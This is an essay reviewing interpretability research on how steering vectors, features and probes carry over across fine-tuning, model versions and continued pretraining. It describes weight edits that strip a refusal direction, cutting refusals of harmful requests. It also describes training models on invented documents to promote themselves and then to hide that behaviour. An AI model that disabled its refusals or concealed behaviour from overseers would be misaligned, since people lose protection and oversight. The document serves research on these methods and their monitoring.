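In an early test of transfer between versions, Stolfo and colleagues computed steering vectors on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and used them to steer the base versions. To compute a vector for JSON, for example, they averaged the difference in activations between requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and the same requests with an instruction to answer in JSON.

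The chat models' vectors made both base models follow format instructions more often, whether or not the prompt stated the instruction. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors. A conciseness vector from the 9B chat model also shortened the base model's answers, and higher strengths shortened them more.

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that chat models may represent instructions more effectively. This is plausible, because if a base model largely ignores an instruction, the difference between its activations with and without that instruction may contain little that is useful for steering. But the test had only 163 prompts, spread over many kinds of instruction. The procedure also used separate prompts to choose the best layer for each instruction and applied no steering when no layer helped, which would have hidden some failures.

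The result also concerns transfer from a later version to an earlier one, while a developer usually needs the reverse. Transfer can work one way and largely fail the other, as it did for the refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B.

### From a chat model to its fine-tunes

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, tested transfer in the more useful direction. They trained their vectors instead of computing them from average activations. Using pairs of opposite answers to the same question, they adjusted each vector so that adding it made the answer with the target behaviour more likely and subtracting it made the other answer more likely. They kept the model's weights fixed.

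In one study, vectors trained on Llama-2-7b-chat for traits such as seeking power or wealth also steered Llama2-Chinese-7b-Chat, which developers outside the study had made by fine-tuning the same chat model with LoRA on Chinese instructions. The vectors worked on questions in Chinese even though they came from English text. They also steered Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which is not a later version of Llama-2-7b-chat because its developers fine-tuned it from the base Llama 2 model, using conversations that users had shared.

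Cao and colleagues describe this transfer as strong, based on GPT-4's ratings of the answers on a scale from 1 to 4. This is good early evidence that a vector can keep working after a LoRA update and a change of language together. Measuring how much of the effect was lost would also require vectors trained on the fine-tuned models.

### Vectors trained to improve reasoning

Sinii and colleagues compared training steering vectors with training all of a model's weights for mathematics. They added a vector at every layer and used reinforcement learning to adjust only these vectors, rewarding correct answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, while training all the weights raised it to 43.8%.

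They then moved the vectors between related models without adjusting them, and measured

normalised gain = (accuracy with borrowed vectors − accuracy without vectors) / (accuracy with own vectors − accuracy without vectors).

A gain of 1 means the borrowed vectors helped as much as the model's own, and a negative gain means they did harm.

| Vectors trained on | Vectors added to | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
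|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Chat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Chat | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Maths | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Chat | Maths | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths | Chat | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the directions are "largely preserved" under fine-tuning and instruction tuning. The first row partly supports this. But the base models' vectors gave only about a third of the possible gain on the maths models, which Alibaba made by training the base models further on mathematical text. Vectors transferred even less well between the chat and maths models, which derive from the same base models.

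How much a model gains from its own vectors also matters. The 1.5B chat model improved from 13.4% to 23.2% with the base model's vectors, nearly matching the 23.8% it reached with its own. For the 7B chat model, 0.55 of the gain is an improvement from 35.8% to 37.5%, because its own vectors reached only 38.9%. The −0.34 in the same column is a loss of about one percentage point.

The Llama result depends on the prompt format. The 0.74 comes from prompting the chat model in the plain-text format used for the base model. In that format, the chat model scored 3.3% without vectors and 17.0% with the base model's vectors. When Sinii and colleagues used a chat template instead, it scored 11.8% without vectors, 11.7% with the base model's vectors and 26.1% with its own. The base model's vectors may mostly have helped the chat model cope with an unfamiliar format, or they may work only in the format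 they were trained on. Either way, they would not have helped a developer who steers the chat model through its normal template.

Some of the gains could come from output patterns that have little to do with reasoning. A single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of that vector's improvement.

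This might also explain why vectors transferred better from base to chat models than from chat to base. The 1.5B base model scored only 0.5% without vectors, so its vectors probably had to supply the basic ability to answer. The chat model already had that ability, so its vectors didn't need to supply it, and the base model would still lack it when using them.

### When an edit survives but its effect doesn't

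Developers can also write some kinds of steering into the weights, so that nothing has to be added while the model runs. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied what further training does to such edits. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they computed

W′ = W − a·d dᵀW,

where d is a direction of length 1 and a sets the strength. At a = 1, the matrix can no longer write anything along d. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens whatever the matrix already writes along d. A vector that adds the same amount to every activation can't go into these matrices in this way, because what they write depends on their input.

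Glass and colleagues edited five instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, either to remove a refusal direction or to strengthen a direction for brief answers. They then trained all the weights further, with supervised fine-tuning on the OpenOrca dataset or with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table shows how much of each edit's effect remained:

preservation = (behaviour before edit − behaviour after training) / (behaviour before edit − behaviour after edit).

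Here, 1 means that the effect stayed the same and 0 means that the behaviour returned to where it had been before the edit.

| Model | Less refusal, supervised | Less refusal, reinforcement learning | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
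| Qwen3 14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |

On average, the edit cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 61%, although only about 0.1% of its examples contained refusals. When the edited models were trained with reinforcement learning instead, the rate was only 7%. Glass and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of the two methods, because the data and settings also differed. The supervised data contained refusals to imitate, while the reinforcement learning only gave low scores to harmful answers.

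Glass and colleagues attribute the losses to how strongly the training opposes the edited behaviour. This fits the refusal results but explains the brevity results less well. OpenOrca has few examples that directly oppose brief answers, yet Qwen3 and SOLAR lost most or all of the effect. Training alone can also change the length of answers, so they ran the reinforcement learning on unedited models as a control. Those models averaged 95.9 tokens per answer, compared with 59.4 for the edited ones, so the edit was responsible for most of the brevity.

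To check whether training had undone the edit itself, they measured how much of each matrix's original ability to write along d had returned:

recovery = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

Recovery averaged 0.4% and never exceeded 0.79%, even where the behaviour had fully returned. A shorter version of the study for an ICLR 2026 workshop, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, had reported recovery of under 2%. The little that training did write along d barely resembled the original weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071.

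Glass and colleagues infer that the models came to produce the behaviour in a different way. In the simplest case, the model learns to refuse along a direction other than d, so removing d completely no longer prevents refusal.

This is plausible, but the recovery figure describes weights rather than activations, and even 0.4% could matter if the restored weights line up with the input. For an input of length 1 with 4,096 entries, random weights with a total length of 1 typically produce an output of about 1/64, or 0.016. Weights with a length of only 0.004 produce 0.004, a quarter as much, if they line up with the input perfectly. The original weights were probably better aligned with harmful prompts than random ones would be, so this comparison is an extreme case. Measuring the trained models' activations along d on harmful prompts would be a more direct test.

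These edits are already in the model during training, so any penalty for the edited behaviour encourages the model to work around them. An old steering vector added to a finished successor avoids this pressure because it wasn't present during training, but it can still stop working if the later layers have changed. In both cases, the developer has to test the model's behaviour again, since the edit or the direction may look intact even if it no longer works.

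### New models pretrained from scratch

When a developer replaces a model with one pretrained separately, an old vector has to be translated into the new model's axes and may not even have the right number of entries. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, for example, compared with 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps between these two base models, which differ in size rather than generation. They ran the same web text through both and fitted

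h_B ≈ h_A P + b

by minimising the squared error. They fitted a second map in the other direction at the same time, with a penalty if going there and back changed the activation.

To move a steering vector v to the new model, they computed vP, without the constant shift b, and rescaled the result to length 1. They also measured the right steering strength again in the new model. The vectors were meant to make the model answer English prompts in another European language. This table shows how often that worked for seven of the 20 languages, compared with vectors computed on the new model.

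| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 20 languages, the 2B model's success rate averaged 54% with its own vectors and 29% with borrowed ones. For the 9B model, the averages were 32% and 22%. The gap is smaller for the 9B model partly because several of its own vectors hardly worked. The borrowed French vector could steer the 9B model into French, so the model's own French vector was a poor standard for comparison.

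Transfer worked better for languages that were more common in web text. This suggests that the map, which Chen and colleagues fitted on web text, had learned too little about the rarer languages.

Vectors for format instructions transferred less well between the chat versions of the two models. They sometimes worked as well as the receiving model's own vectors, but never better. Chen and colleagues suspect the chat template is the cause, because they computed these vectors at the last token of a templated prompt but fitted the map on web text without template tokens.

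## How long do features and probes last when pretraining continues?

Developers sometimes continue pretraining a finished base model instead of training it for chat or safety. They might use a large amount of computer code, for example, or newer web text. The Qwen2.5 maths models were trained this way.

How well an old probe works after further pretraining should depend on whether the features it reads had already formed and how much they change afterwards. Researchers have studied both using models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining.

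### When do features form?

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of a model at once, instead of on two models. Each latent has one direction per snapshot, and a direction with almost no length suggests that the feature is absent from that snapshot. They used the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two open models trained for 143,000 steps.

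Some features, mostly for specific tokens, already existed in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% through training. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often words and pairs of words occur. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000 or so, while those that recognise a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

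Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 snapshots. This is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because 11 of the snapshots come from before that step.

The directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most features turned so far that their old and new directions were nearly perpendicular. They turned more slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after the turn. A probe fitted before step 1,000 would probably fail on the finished model, even if the feature it detects was there all along.

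Crosscoders may overstate how long features last, since they favour latents that help reconstruct several models' activations. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used a method more likely to understate how long features last. They trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, then matched latents whose activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this kind of matching is error-prone, because SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. A feature can then seem to vanish when only the SAE's dictionary has changed.

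With this method, features whose activity was spread widely over the text survived far more often than features active in only a little of it. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the most widely active quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the most narrowly active quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. The true rates for narrow features are probably higher, but even a much better matching method might not close a gap this large.

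### Old features with new directions

Stecher and colleagues selected about 50 stable features in each model, which matched across at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. They found that the inputs activating these features were largely settled by step 1,000, although the features' directions at that step had almost no similarity to the final ones. Features that were not selected for stability may well change more.

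They also tested how much the directions matter by replacing these features' directions in the final Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). The old directions were useless to the later layers, even though the features still responded to much the same inputs. A steering vector taken at step 1,000 would probably fail in the final model for the same reason.

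Xu, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, also found that feature directions kept drifting after the features had formed, and settled fully only late in training. If this is true of larger models, a probe fitted near the end of pretraining should last longer than one fitted early.

The features a model uses for a task can also change while its performance stays the same. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models of about a billion parameters each. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion tokens.

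Most of the features that were important at 4 billion tokens still mattered at the end, but many did not. One feature that detects compound nouns in scientific writing mattered only at 4 billion tokens, and another for prepositions mattered almost only at 286 billion. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features shared between languages gradually replaced features for single languages. Accuracy alone would not have shown these changes.

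### Probes that predict success

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on later checkpoints of the same pretraining run. The probes estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, without making it write an answer. Each training label was the share of correct answers a checkpoint gave in eight attempts at a question. The questions came from six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming.

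These probes are much more complex than a single direction. The one that worked best, the submodel probe, is a small transformer that runs alongside the language model. Each of its layers combines the probe's previous state with the activations from the matching layer of the language model, and the last layer outputs a probability of success. The LoRA probe instead adds small adapters to the language model's weight matrices, so that the model itself predicts success.

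The table gives each probe's AUC for separating questions that the model usually gets right from the rest, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model and probe | Steps, old → new checkpoint | Old probe, old checkpoint | Old probe, new checkpoint | New probe, new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, submodel | 200,000 → 1,400,000 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRA | 200,000 → 1,400,000 | 0.674 | 0.583 | 0.674 |
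| Apertus 8B, submodel | 400,000 → 2,627,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |

On the final OLMo 3 checkpoint, the old submodel probe had an AUC of 0.751 and the old LoRA probe had 0.568. The submodel probe lasted well on both models, so the type of probe explains the difference. The old submodel probes in the table kept 85–89% of a new probe's AUC above 0.5, and the LoRA probe kept 48%.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to what each probe depends on. Training fits a LoRA probe's adapters to one checkpoint's weights, so they may stop predicting success once further pretraining changes those weights. The submodel probe only reads activations, which they argue change more smoothly than weights. This is plausible, but the LoRA probe was also much less accurate from the start, so it may have relied on less stable cues.

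They conclude that the link between activations and success is an "invariant property" of the architecture. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong, because the probe could have learned mainly which questions are hard. A competition problem that is hard for an early checkpoint will usually be hard for a later one too, so such a probe would transfer even if it had picked up little information about the model's own abilities.

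A test with deliberately damaged models suggests that this is a large part of what the probe learned. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of OLMo 3, the model's average score fell from 0.498 to 0.292. The average score predicted by the probe fell less than a third as much, from 0.516 to 0.456, and the probe's AUC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760. The probe did respond to the damage, which a predictor given only the questions couldn't have done, but it ranked the questions much better than it estimated the model's score.

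These results also provide little evidence about simpler probes. A linear version had an AUC of only 0.581 on the checkpoint it was trained on, so it had hardly any accuracy to lose.

### Documents that change what a model believes

Developers sometimes train a model on invented documents to change its beliefs, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of this training on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. Their documents described a model with an unusual behaviour, such as promoting itself, and mentioned invented companies and people as if they were real.

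They used these documents to train LoRA adapters either directly on the post-trained model or on the base model. In the second case, which they call grafting, they then added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model.

They also fitted linear truth probes to the unaltered models, using unrelated factual statements, and applied them to the altered models without refitting. This table shows how well the probes separated statements about real things from statements about fictional ones, averaged over four behaviours. The models in the last two columns had a second stage of training, on chat transcripts that taught them to hide the behaviour.

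| Model | Unaltered | Direct training | Grafting | Direct training, second stage | Grafting, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The drop from 0.84 to 0.65 corresponds to losing about 60% of d′, far more than most of the official releases in earlier sections caused. Llama was much less affected, but it isn't clear why, because it is both larger and from a different family.

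A lower AUC here doesn't necessarily mean the probe has become stale. Direct training also made Qwen's answers less realistic, for instance raising the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. If the model has really become less sure that Harry Potter is fictional, a truth probe that still works perfectly should give "Harry Potter exists" a higher score, which lowers its AUC when measured against the facts.

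Changed beliefs probably aren't the whole explanation, though. In the model's answers, made-up things came to seem more real. But in another of the paper's probe measurements on Qwen, the main change was that real things came to seem less real. Their average score fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. A probe that just followed the model's answers would have shown the opposite pattern.

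The second stage of training also restored most of Qwen's lost AUC after grafting, raising it from 0.75 to 0.83. So more training doesn't always make an old probe worse, and whatever the probe detects can't have been permanently erased.

Grafting also shows that a weight change can persist across post-training. The adapters were trained only on the base model, but the grafted models treated the invented companies and people as real at least as strongly as the directly trained models did. This would be unlikely if post-training had thoroughly rearranged the base model's internal axes.

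### Has the model forgotten, or does it represent things differently?

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured forgetting question by question, because an average can hide it. If a model forgets one American president and learns another, its average score stays the same. They counted the share F of questions that a model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the share expected from guessing. For questions with k options and accuracies a before and a′ after, this share is

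F_chance = (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′).

With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, guessing alone would change 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of the answers from right to wrong. If 10% of the answers changed this way, about 7% would count as real forgetting, although the average score stayed the same.

By this measure, the continued pretraining that produced Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math caused low to moderate forgetting. The forgetting affected all kinds of knowledge. It was considerably greater in the maths models than in the coding models, and slightly lower in larger models.

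Some of this forgetting may only be a change in how the models answer. In a supplementary test, a coding model could answer a simple question about an American president and then add code, which made the intended answer hard to extract. Giving the models a few examples reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer wrongly after training because the question no longer elicits knowledge it still has.

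Answers alone therefore can't tell us what happened inside the model. One would also need a frozen probe and a new probe for the same facts, both of which worked well before the update:

| Answer after the update | Frozen probe | New probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Works | Works | The readout or answer format changed |
| Right | Fails | Works | The representation moved, and the model adapted to it |
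| Wrong | Fails | Works | The representation moved, and the model uses it less well |
| Wrong | Fails | Fails | The model lost the information, or a linear probe can no longer find it |

None of these studies of continued training made all three measurements. Harmon and colleagues looked only at answers, while Liu and colleagues compared old and new probes for success, not for particular facts.

### Longer training on different data

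Few studies so far have combined long training with a large change in data. The Apertus probe lasted through 85% of the model's pretraining, but that was the rest of the same run rather than a new run on a different kind of text. The truth probes were tested on models trained further on new and misleading documents, but only with brief adapter training.

*NeuroFilter* comes closest to testing a linear probe after a large change in data. On a coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's accuracy at a fixed threshold fell at most layers. A fuller test would fit probes for harmful requests on the general Qwen2.5 base models, apply them to the coding and maths versions, and compare them with new probes fitted on those versions. The models are all public, so this test would need no new pretraining.

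Testing other changes would require new training runs. These changes include adding a language the model has hardly seen, which could merge or split features as in BLOOM, and continuing for trillions of tokens after the planned end of pretraining. Xu and colleagues observed that directions settle late in pretraining, but this may depend on the low learning rates typical of that stage, so raising the learning rate again for a new run could also affect them.
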